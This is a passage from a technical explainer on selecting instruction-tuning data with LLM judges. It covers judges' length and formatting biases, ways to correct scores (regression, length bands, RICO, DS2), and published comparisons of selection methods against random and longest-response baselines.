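| Higher | Lower | The judge rewards length, and perhaps completeness too |
| The same | Lower | The judge responds to content |
| Lower | Lower | The judge penalises both padding and missing content |
| The same | The same | The judge barely notices what the response contains |

None of Soumik's five judges fell into the last group. If the score differences between the padded copies and the originals have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average over 200 pairs has a standard error of 0.07, so the test can detect a bias of about 0.15 points or more.

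The developer can check whether a bias of that size matters by padding the examples just below the cut-off, recalculating their combined scores and counting how many would now enter the kept set. If padding alone lifts a third of them over the cut-off, the bias determines the outcome in many close cases.

### Reading the short examples that were dropped

In the last check, people read perhaps 100 short examples from just below the cut-off and 100 long ones from just above it, in random order and without seeing the scores. Examples this close to the cut-off should be about equally good. If the readers accept 80% of the short, rejected examples but only 65% of the long, selected ones, the ranking favours length over quality.

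Pang and colleagues list scores that show what readers checking the data might find. GPT-4o-mini gave 2 out of 5 to "Rusty Red" as an answer to a question about the colour of Mars, but 5 to a full sentence saying that Mars is called the Red Planet because of its reddish colour. It gave 1 to the correct hexadecimal form of 74, which came with no explanation. The prompt's criteria were rarity, complexity and informativeness, so the low scores may come from those criteria rather than from mistakes by the judge. If so, the developer should change the criteria before correcting the scores.

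### Subtracting the effect of length

If the checks reveal a tilt, the developer can fit a straight line through the scores and lengths and subtract its slope. For an example with score $s$ and length $\ell$, in a pool with average length $\bar\ell$, the adjusted score is

$$s' = s - b(\ell - \bar\ell), \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar\ell)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar\ell)^2}.$$

In five invented examples, with length measured in hundreds of words, the average length is 3. The slope is 3.0 / 10 = 0.30 points per 100 words.

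| Example | Length | Score | Adjusted with slope 0.30 | Adjusted with slope 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| C | 3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| D | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| E | 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The original ranking is E, C, D, A, B. Subtracting the full slope changes it to A, C, E, D, B. With a budget of two, the selection changes from E and C to A and C, and its average length falls from 400 words to 200.

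Subtracting the whole slope may not be an improvement, because the slope can reflect real merit in the longer examples as well as the judge's bias, and the subtraction removes both. If a paired test found that the judge adds only 0.10 points per 100 words of padding, the developer should subtract only that amount. The last column of the table applies this smaller correction, which leaves the original ranking unchanged.

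Before multiplying scores, the developer should adjust each one for the length of the text it rates. The formula above leaves the pool's average score unchanged. If it centred the adjusted scores on zero instead, two scores of −1 would multiply to +1, and an example that was poor on both measures would rank above an average one.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested more flexible versions of this correction on reward models. One subtracts the average score of responses of similar length. Another, locally weighted regression, fits a separate line around each length and gives nearby points more weight, so the correction can follow a curve. Correcting for length raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

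These results depend on the assumption that true quality doesn't vary with length. Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to compare responses to the same prompt, whereas data selection compares responses to different prompts. A response that proves a theorem is usually longer than one that names a capital city, and may be more useful for training. It is therefore safer to correct scores within each task type than across the whole pool.

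A simpler method subtracts a fixed penalty per character. Huang and colleagues' comparison included a common setting of 0.001, which takes 1 point off for every 1,000 characters. That would be severe on a scale of 1 to 6, so a developer needs to check the scale before copying the number.

### Selecting within length bands

The developer can also control for length without a regression by sorting the pool by response length, dividing it into, say, five equal bands, and keeping the top 5% of each. The kept set then has about the same mix of lengths as the pool, whatever the relationship between score and length. A regression doesn't guarantee this because it equalises only the average scores. If the scores of long responses vary more than those of short ones, long responses can still take most of the top places.

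Length bands force the selection to include examples of every length, even if the short ones are mostly bad. Setting a minimum quality score for all bands limits this problem but leaves some places unfilled. Bands also preserve any skew already in the pool. They work best within task types, since the shortest band of a mixed pool may consist largely of classification examples.

The developer can also train the scorer to correct for length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), which selects pairs of preferred and rejected responses, trains its reward models on a length-balanced sample. It also treats the reward as the sum of a quality part and a part proportional to length, and adds a length penalty to the training objective so that the scores mainly reflect quality. If the scorer learns this well, later steps need no length correction, but changing the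 penalty requires retraining the scorer.

### Averaging over turns

Adding up scores over turns favors long conversations. If the kept set contains too many of them, averaging the scores instead removes this advantage. Under strict selection, though, averaging can favor short conversations, because extreme averages are rarer in long ones, where good and weak turns partly cancel out.

Averaging scores over turns can keep multi-turn conversations out of the selected set. Suppose the product of quality and complexity has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5 for each turn. The top 2% of single-turn examples then score above about 22. If the turns are independent, the average over four turns has a standard deviation of 2.5, so almost no four-turn conversations would reach 22, which is four standard deviations above the mean. The effect is weaker when turns in the same conversation resemble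 one another, as they usually do. A developer can avoid it by ranking single-turn and multi-turn examples separately and selecting a set number from each group.

### Changing what the judge sees

Formatting is easier to correct before scoring. Soumik recommends either putting all answers into the same format or telling the judge to ignore formatting. For data selection, the judge can score plain-text copies while the developer keeps the originals for training. But the judge then can't give credit for a table or code block that makes an answer clearer.

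Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped somewhat in Soumik's tests, lowering the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. But no strategy he tested consistently reduced length bias across all the judges.

Another option is to retrain the judge. Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had an attractive but irrelevant feature. They report that this reduced the biases while mostly preserving the judges' general ability.

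### Adding a second judge or another kind of signal

A judge from another family won't share the first judge's preference for its own family's writing, but it may share other biases. In Soumik's tests, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured markdown. The choice of second judge should therefore depend on the paired tests. For length, Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more useful partner for Gemini 2.5 Pro than Llama 3.3 70B, which preferred long answers even more strongly than Gemini did.

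Pang and colleagues found little benefit from pooling the top choices of three judges from different families (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct). They combined about 8,000 examples with a score of 5 and 2,000 that all three judges had scored 4. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 58.2 on five benchmarks when trained on this set, compared with 57.4 for random selection. Mistral-7B averaged 48.9, compared with 49.3 for random selection. The test didn't measure length or style, so it shows only that using several families wasn't enough to produce a good selection.

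A program can check some responses without relying on a judge model's preferences, by running code against tests or comparing the final result of a calculation with the correct one. Padding doesn't affect the outcome, but a rambling explanation can still pass. These checks work well as a filter before ranking, provided the developer also confirms that they don't reject correct answers in an unexpected format.

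### RICO's comparison with random text

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RICO*, use another signal that isn't a judge's opinion. They put a candidate example in a model's prompt and measure how much it helps the model predict the answers to other questions. A useful example should lower the perplexity of those answers, but they noticed that longer inputs tend to lower perplexity even when the inputs are uninformative.

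To correct for this, they compare each candidate $T_j$ with a random, meaningless sequence of the same length, $T_j^{\text{rand}}$. For a question and its answer $S_i$, the score is

$$\text{RICO}(T_j \to S_i) = \frac{\text{PPL}(S_i \mid T_j^{\text{rand}}) - \text{PPL}(S_i \mid T_j)}{\text{PPL}(S_i) + \epsilon}.$$

PPL is the perplexity of the answer, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the perplexity is 8 without any example, 7 with random text and 6 with the candidate. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the score is (7 − 6)/8, or 0.125. Without the adjustment, it would be (8 − 6)/8, or 0.25, so half of the apparent benefit came from length alone.

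The final score averages this value over 1,020 questions. Because that takes many calculations per candidate, Yang and colleagues train a model on 4,500 scored examples to recognise the most useful ones in the rest of the pool.

This adjustment uses random text of the same length as the baseline, so any benefit beyond that baseline must come from the content. Unlike a regression, it doesn't penalise a long example for containing more useful material. The method can't be applied directly to a judge's scores, because a judge would rate random text as worthless at any length, but padded copies are the closest equivalent.

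Yang and colleagues also ran the method without the length adjustment, training Llama-3.1-8B on 1% of Alpaca. The adjusted version gave the better model, which is direct evidence for the correction, but the selection contained only about 520 examples. With 15% of Alpaca, the complete method averaged 43.37 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 40.52 for random selection and 37.95 for the full pool. These figures don't isolate the length adjustment, and 15% was the best of several sizes tried on the same benchmarks. An earlier version of the paper, *RICo* (2025), acknowledges that putting an example in the prompt only approximates the effect of training on it.

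### DS2: estimating errors from similar examples

DS2 tries to correct a judge's errors without human ratings. It assumes that examples with similar embeddings deserve the same score, so disagreement among their scores reveals mistakes. Pang and colleagues use six score levels, from 0 to 5, and proceed as follows:

1. A judge scores every example, and an embedding model finds each example's two nearest neighbours.
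2. The method counts how often each combination of scores occurs in these groups of three.
3. From the counts, it estimates the share $p_i$ of examples whose true score is $i$, and the probability $T_{ij}$ that the judge gives a $j$ when the true score is $i$.
4. It estimates how many of the $N_i$ examples that received score $i$ are wrong, using Bayes' rule:

$$\tilde N_i \approx N_i\left(1 - \frac{T_{ii}\,p_i}{P(\text{judge gives } i)}\right).$$

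5. Among the examples with score $i$, it flags the $\tilde N_i$ that agree least with their neighbours and replaces their scores with the ones the neighbours suggest.
6. It ranks the pool by corrected score, puts the most unusual examples first within each level, and keeps the top 10,000.

A case with only two scores, good and bad, shows how the third step can work without knowing the truth. Suppose 60% of the pool is good, and the judge calls 90% of good examples and 20% of bad ones good. If its errors on neighbours are independent, the expected shares are:

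- One example called good: $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$
- Two neighbours both called good: $0.6 \times 0.9^2 + 0.4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.502$
- Three neighbours all called good: $0.6 \times 0.9^3 + 0.4 \times 0.2^3 = 0.4406$

The developer can observe these three shares and, assuming the judge is better than chance, solve for the three unknowns (60%, 90% and 20%). Bayes' rule then gives the share of mistakes among the examples called good, $1 - 0.9 \times 0.6 / 0.62$, or about 13%.

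As a side effect, the correction tends to lower high scores when they are rare, because most neighbours of an example with a 5 may have a 3. Pang and colleagues added a confidence measure to limit this, but the number of high scores still fell.

#### Results with and without the correction

The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average results on five benchmarks before and after the score correction. Pang and colleagues also applied the correction to their own versions of AlpaGasus and Deita.

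| Selection method | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Mistral-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | 58.1 → 59.5 | 58.1 → 58.2 | 58.7 → 58.3 |
| Deita | 59.7 → 60.6 | 56.6 → 58.9 | 59.7 → 60.0 |
| DS2 | 60.2 → 61.4 | 59.2 → 60.2 | 60.7 → 61.1 |

DS2 did better with 3.3% of the data than training on the full pool, which scored 57.7. When the same tests with Mistral-7B as the trained model are included, the correction helped in 15 of 18 cases, with an average gain of 0.7 points. The gains are small, given that some benchmarks used only part of the test questions, but their consistency suggests that the correction is useful. DS2's advantage over the full pool is less general. With LLaMA-2-7B, DS2 scored between 36.6 and 38.0, depending on the judge, while the full pool scored 38.0.

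Pang and colleagues also point out that neighbours' scores agree more closely after the correction. With Llama as the judge, the share of groups with an average gap of at most 1 point rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. This is weak evidence that the new scores are more accurate, because the correction moves scores towards those of their neighbours.

#### Why DS2 can miss a shared bias

DS2 can't detect a bias that affects all the examples in a neighbourhood equally. In the two-score case, suppose a quarter of the bad examples, or 10% of the pool, are padded answers whose neighbours are also padded. If the judge calls 90% of them good, the same share as for truly good examples, every count is the same as if 70% of the pool were good. DS2 would then report that 70% is good and treat the padded answers as correctly scored.

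DS2 can detect some length bias when short and long answers are neighbours. The two answers about the colour of Mars were neighbours with scores of 2 and 5, and DS2 counts a gap like that as disagreement. But it adjusts scores towards the neighbourhood, so it may lower the long answer's score or raise the short one's, regardless of which score is right.

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the same error rates for all kinds of examples, and suggest estimating separate rates for different groups. Separate rates for long and short examples still wouldn't reveal the bias in the two-score case, because the scores for the padded answers would still agree with one another. A paired test would reveal it, because it compares each padded answer with its unpadded version.

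## Testing whether the selection helped

A selection method has to produce a better model than simpler ways of using the same pool. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Train the same model on | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| As many random examples as the method keeps | Did the choice of examples matter, or only their number? |
| The examples with the longest responses | Would choosing long text have done as well? |
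| The top examples by quality alone and by complexity alone | Did combining the scores help? |
| The full pool | Did discarding the rest cost anything? |
| Nothing, if the model is already instruction-tuned | Did the training help at all? |

*OnceSelect* (2026), which selects data for models that process both images and text, includes the random and length comparisons for these reasons. It also uses the same starting model, optimizer, hyperparameters, random seed and evaluation code for every method it compares, so that only the selected examples differ.

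One random subset is too few for a comparison, because results vary between random subsets. A method no better than random selection has a one in two chance of beating a single random subset, but only a one in six chance of beating all five if five are used.

### Deita's results in 2023

Liu and colleagues used the complete Deita method to keep 6,000 examples from their strong pool and trained LLaMA-1 13B on them. They compared the model with four others, using MT-Bench and the early version of AlpacaEval:

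| Training data | Examples kept | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6,000 | 5.84 | 73.91% |
| AlpaGasus method, 50,000 examples scored | 6,000 | 5.61 | 71.21% |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 4.29 | 41.98% |
| Topic and intention tags | 6,000 | 6.09 | 72.80% |
| Deita | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.08% |

LIMA is a set of 1,000 examples that people wrote or picked. The AlpaGasus method was at a disadvantage because it chose from only a sixth of the pool.

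Deita also scored higher on MT-Bench than selecting the 6,000 longest responses, which scored 5.94 on this pool, or selecting by either of its two scores alone. Its 3.2-point lead over random selection on AlpacaEval is less certain, because each win rate is measured on 805 instructions and has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A larger random subset, of 10,000 examples, scored 71.52%, 2.4 points below the random subset of 6,000.

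With 10,000 examples and newer base models, the gaps were much wider:

| Base model | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, Deita | AlpacaEval, random | AlpacaEval, Deita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 13B | 6.03 | 6.60 | 71.52% | 78.01% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 5.78 | 6.79 | 65.19% | 81.09% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.89 | 7.32 | 56.90% | 81.67% |

The gap widened partly because the newer models, when trained on random data, scored lower than LLaMA-1 on both tests. That is odd, because they are stronger base models. The training settings may have been unsuited to the random data, or the random subsets may have been poor.

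Liu and colleagues also tested the models on four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. With 10,000 training examples, LLaMA-1 averaged 64.27 when Deita selected the data and 60.14 when the data was selected at random. For LLaMA-2, the averages were 62.71 and 61.32. Most of the LLaMA-1 gain came from MMLU, where the Deita model scored 60.60 and the random-selection model scored 47.35. WizardLM and Vicuna, which have the same base model, scored about 53. All of the LLaMA-2 gain came from TruthfulQA, where Deita scored almost ten points higher than random selection. It tied on MMLU and did slightly worse on ARC and HellaSwag.

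Liu and colleagues first tried having paid crowd workers compare the models, but their judgments were inconsistent. Four fellow researchers then compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the Deita model's answer in 34% of cases and the random-selection model's in 23%, and saw no significant difference in 43%. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that wide among the 57 clear preferences would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The result favors the Deita model, as MT-Bench did, but is weak evidence by itself.

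Deita needed only 3,000 examples to match training on all 300,000, and the decline described earlier set in only at larger budgets.

### The longest responses as a rival

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested a selection rule that needs no judge. They trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared the result with the same model trained separately on LIMA, the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest AlpaGasus scores, and the full Alpaca data. Most of the longest responses had scored only 3.5 with the AlpaGasus prompt, so the two 1,000-example Alpaca subsets barely overlapped.

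GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 each compared the models' answers to 1,030 instructions from five test sets. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the model trained on the longest responses:

| Opponent's training data | GPT-4 as judge | PaLM-2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 46.3 / 25.4 / 28.3 | 47.0 / 26.9 / 26.1 |
| Top 1,000 by AlpaGasus score | 67.7 / 16.5 / 15.8 | 71.9 / 20.8 / 7.3 |
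| Full Alpaca | 72.4 / 12.4 / 15.2 | 78.1 / 15.2 / 6.7 |

The longest 9,000 examples also beat the 9,000 that AlpaGasus originally kept. 1,000 random examples lost to the longest 1,000 in 72.1% of comparisons and won in 9.9%.

These subsets have the same number of examples but different amounts of text. Responses averaged 257 tokens in the longest-response subset and 64 in the AlpaGasus subset, so the winning model trained on about four times as much response text. Comparing it with a model trained on about 4,000 examples from the top of the AlpaGasus ranking would have separated the benefit of long answers from the benefit of more text.

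The advantage also depended on the pool. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on Evol-Instruct, a collection of 70,000 examples that they consider better than Alpaca. There the longest 1,000 beat the top 1,000 by AlpaGasus score on three of the five test sets, tied on one and lost narrowly on one. On AlpacaEval, the judge's selection had a slightly higher win rate, 4.32% against 4.09%, although the model trained on it wrote shorter answers. So when a pool has fewer bad responses, a judge's scores may be about as good a guide as length.

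### Does the judges' taste for length explain the result?

On AlpacaEval, the Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest responses wrote answers averaging 1,810 characters, compared with 586 for the one trained on full Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked whether the judges, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, were simply favoring longer answers. They concluded that the judges were not, and called their evidence conclusive.

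Their most direct evidence comes from comparing the models again with answers of similar length. For Llama-2-7B, they prevented the rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. For Mistral-7B, they asked the rivals for a certain number of paragraphs and, in the comparison with AlpaGasus, asked their own model to be brief. The table gives the lead under GPT-4, meaning the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, with the average answer lengths in tokens:

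| Model and opponent | Lead at natural lengths | Lead at similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AlpaGasus top 1,000 | 51.9 (225 against 100) | 34.0 (202 against 153) |
| Llama-2-7B, full Alpaca | 57.2 (225 against 86) | 48.9 (202 against 199) |
| Mistral-7B, AlpaGasus top 1,000 | 52.9 (184 against 106) | 13.4 (158 against 143) |
| Mistral-7B, full Alpaca | 69.3 (184 against 86) | 33.1 (184 against 197) |

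Matching the lengths never eliminated the lead, so length alone doesn't explain it. But with Mistral-7B, matching removed three quarters of the lead over AlpaGasus and half of the lead over full Alpaca. Some of the lead it removed may have reflected better answers, since a longer answer can contain more useful material.

The Llama-2 test looks better for the longest responses, but it is less fair. A model that can't stop after finishing its answer will probably ramble or repeat itself, which makes the rivals' answers worse as well as longer. The AlpaGasus model's answers were also still a quarter shorter.

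Zhao and colleagues also doubled the maximum answer length on AlpacaEval from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer grew by several hundred characters, but the win rate hardly changed. The higher limit can only change answers that had already reached 2,048 tokens, so the test shows that the judge doesn't reward additions to extremely long answers. It doesn't show whether the judge prefers a 225-token answer to an 86-token one.

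The comparison with LIMA is better evidence because the two Llama-2-7B models wrote answers of similar length on the five test sets (225 and 212 tokens). The model trained on the longest Alpaca responses still won more often. The result reversed with Llama-2-13B, where the model trained on LIMA won 44.3% of the comparisons and lost 36.2%.

In Zhao and colleagues' human study, people also preferred the longer answers, giving 71.0% of 425 votes on 100 instructions to the model trained on the longest responses. Zhao and colleagues told voters to ignore length, but it may still have influenced them. The study compared this model only with one trained on full Alpaca, so it supports the claim that the subset beats the full pool, but not the claim that selecting by length beats selecting by AlpaGasus's scores.

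The lead over AlpaGasus disappeared on tests that don't use a judge. Across four multiple-choice benchmarks, Llama-2-7B averaged 54.1 after training on the longest responses, 54.4 after training on the AlpaGasus selection and 53.1 with no tuning. The two tuned models also scored similarly on three summarisation tests that count the words and phrases shared with a reference summary. This could mean that the judges overrated the long answers, or that these tests don't measure what made those answers better.

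Style is harder to rule out than length. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise and rewrite the 1,000 longest responses, with a prompt that suggested bullet points and more comprehensive wording. Training on the rewritten responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%, while the answers became slightly shorter. This is evidence against a length effect, as they argue, but a judge that scores well-formatted answers higher would produce the same result.

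The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Zhao and colleagues draw. Long responses were useful training data in Alpaca, and probably better than the AlpaGasus selection for open-ended answers, but much of the lead comes from how much the models wrote. Zhao and colleagues report raw AlpacaEval win rates, without the later correction for length.

### Does selection beat random examples?

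Two studies from 2024 found that elaborate selection methods often do little better than random selection. One of them, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, used several methods to select 10,000 examples each and compared the results with those from five random subsets. On large and varied collections, no method consistently beat the random average by more than 1%, and none was significantly better in a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups of results.

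That test may have had little chance of finding a difference. If it compared one result from each method with five random results, the p-value could not fall below 1/6, even for a method that beat all five. The small size of the gains is therefore better evidence than the lack of significance.

*Chasing Random* (2024) varied the dataset, the budget and the benchmark, and found that selection methods that did well in one setting could do worse than random selection in another. Selection also often cost more than training on the full dataset. For its cost comparison at a budget of 1,000, the paper used the worst of its random subsets, which should have favored the selection methods.

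Results differ somewhat for large budgets. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, random selection beat all but two of the methods. The best method, RDS+, doesn't use a judge's scores, and it beat a balanced random sample at every size tested. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, RDS+ averaged 50.8, compared with 50.9 for the full pool, and it beat the full pool when it kept more than a million. When the computation for selection is counted along with training, RDS+ was worthwhile only from about 326,000 examples upward.

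More recent results are mixed. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* kept 10,000 examples from each of three pools and beat the best rival method by about 2% to 3% with a Llama 3 model and typically 1% to 2% with a Qwen2.5 model. Its largest gains over the full pool were 4.89 and 3.29 points, on a noisy collection. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, subsets of 10% beat the full dataset on nearly every test. Deita beat selection by instruction-following difficulty on the reasoning benchmark BBH but lost to it on AlpacaEval, so which of these older methods looks better depends on the test. Mirza and colleagues' pipeline, LASER, beat random selection on average with an ordinary pool but not with a skewed one.

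*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found no benefit from selection. It scored 62,562 reasoning examples by the structure of their reasoning, without a judge model, and trained on the top 15,607. The model averaged 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the same number of random examples and 69.5 for the full set. The paper had predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points. In its earlier work, smaller sets had seemed better only because they came from different collections.

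In *CrowdSelect*, Li and colleagues averaged three runs of each experiment and included the models before tuning. Their scores come from the ratings that reward models gave to many models' answers. The table gives MT-Bench results, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Model | Untuned | Random | Instruction-following difficulty | Best single score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.30 | 4.41 | 3.96 | 5.09 | 5.13 |
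| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.20 | 6.36 | 6.24 | 6.65 | 7.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.04 | 6.50 | 5.83 | 7.08 | 6.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.14 | 6.79 | 6.73 | 7.29 | 7.13 |

Selecting data by the combined score beat random selection for all four models. For both Qwen models, however, one of the three scores did better alone, though choosing the best of three after seeing the results biases the comparison in favor of single scores. Tuning on random examples made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct worse than it was without tuning, while tuning on examples selected by the combined score left it about the same. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K for two of their three models.

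These results show that selection can help, especially with noisy pools, but that no method based on a judge's scores reliably beats random selection across pools, models and tests. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in the 2026 comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear how much of this holds for the strongest current base models.

### When the selector and the evaluator share a bias

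Many of these results also depend on a judge model's opinion of the trained model's answers. Suppose a selection method changes the merit of those answers by $\Delta m$ points and their length by $\Delta \ell$ hundred words, and the evaluator adds $\beta_E$ points for every 100 words, whatever they contain. The test score then changes by

$$\Delta s = \Delta m + \beta_E\,\Delta \ell.$$

If the method favours long responses, $\Delta \ell$ will tend to be positive. Suppose this method improves merit by 0.1 points and adds 150 words, while an unbiased method improves merit by 0.2 points and adds none. An evaluator with $\beta_E = 0.2$ would give the biased method a gain of 0.4 and the unbiased one 0.2. The developer would pick the worse kept set, and the test would seem to confirm that the selection worked.

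Length bias distorts the comparison only if the selection changes text length and the evaluator's scores depend on length. Using different models for selection and evaluation doesn't prevent this when both favour long text. AlpaGasus and Deita both used ChatGPT for selection and GPT-4 for evaluation, so their human comparisons matter despite their small size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, PaLM-2 agreed with GPT-4, which rules out a quirk of one model but not a preference that both share.

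An experiment by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, shows how the choice of evaluator can reverse the result:

1. GPT-4o scored the answers to 142 questions, and the team took the 50 questions whose answers scored highest.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each clean answer to add one of eleven biasing features, such as padding, emotional wording or irrelevant citations. It revised the answer until it again scored at least 9 out of 10.
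3. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10, 30 or 50 of the clean answers, or on as many high-scoring biased ones.
4. GPT-4o and JudgeLM, an open model trained to judge, scored the tuned models' answers to the other 92 questions.

| Training data | GPT-4o's score | JudgeLM's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 clean answers | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 10 biased answers | 8.26 | 8.70 |
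| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 clean answers | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 biased answers | 8.79 | 7.99 |

With GPT-4o as the evaluator, training on ten clean answers raised the score by 0.79 points, while training on ten biased ones raised it by only 0.20. JudgeLM rated the models trained on biased answers higher at all three sizes. The choice of evaluator therefore determined which training data appeared better.

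Gao and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that biased data degrades a model, but their experiment is circular because GPT-4o helped choose the clean answers, wrote the biased ones and graded the models. The biased answers may also have been worse in substance, since one of the eleven features was a factual error. On two sets of difficult questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both judges preferred the model trained on 50 clean answers, which supports Gao and colleagues' interpretation. However, the team reports judges' scores instead of accuracy, even though these questions have correct answers.

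Mixing the answers with 1,000 Alpaca examples nearly eliminated the difference between the clean and biased ones, so a few biased answers did little harm within a larger set. This offers only limited reassurance for data selection, where a biased score can skew most of the kept set rather than just 5% of it.

### More independent tests

Length-controlled win rates reduce the evaluator's length bias and need no new data. Since the correction can also remove credit for useful detail, a developer should report the raw and corrected win rates along with the average answer length. If a method leads only on the raw win rate, the lead is probably due to length.

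Tasks with checkable answers can be scored without a judge model. *MADS* compares its selection with Deita and other methods mostly on such tasks, including school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and code that has to pass tests. But these tasks don't measure whether advice is clear or a story is good, so they can't replace a test of open-ended answers if the model is meant to write them.

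For open-ended answers, people can compare the models without knowing which model produced which answer. People have a length bias too, so the developer can also report results separately for pairs of similar length. Such studies need more prompts than most papers use. If people who have a preference choose the better model 60% of the time, the developer needs about 190 clear preferences for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 43% of comparisons are ties, as in Deita's study, that takes about 340 prompts. If people choose the better model only 55% of the time, it takes almost 1,400 prompts at the same tie rate.

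Repeating the training also makes the comparison more reliable. If a developer trains three models on the selected data and five on different random subsets, and the two kinds of data are equally good, the chance that all three beat all five is 1 in 56. Such a result is therefore much stronger evidence than one win over one random subset. For a small model and a few thousand training examples, the eight runs may cost less than scoring the pool.
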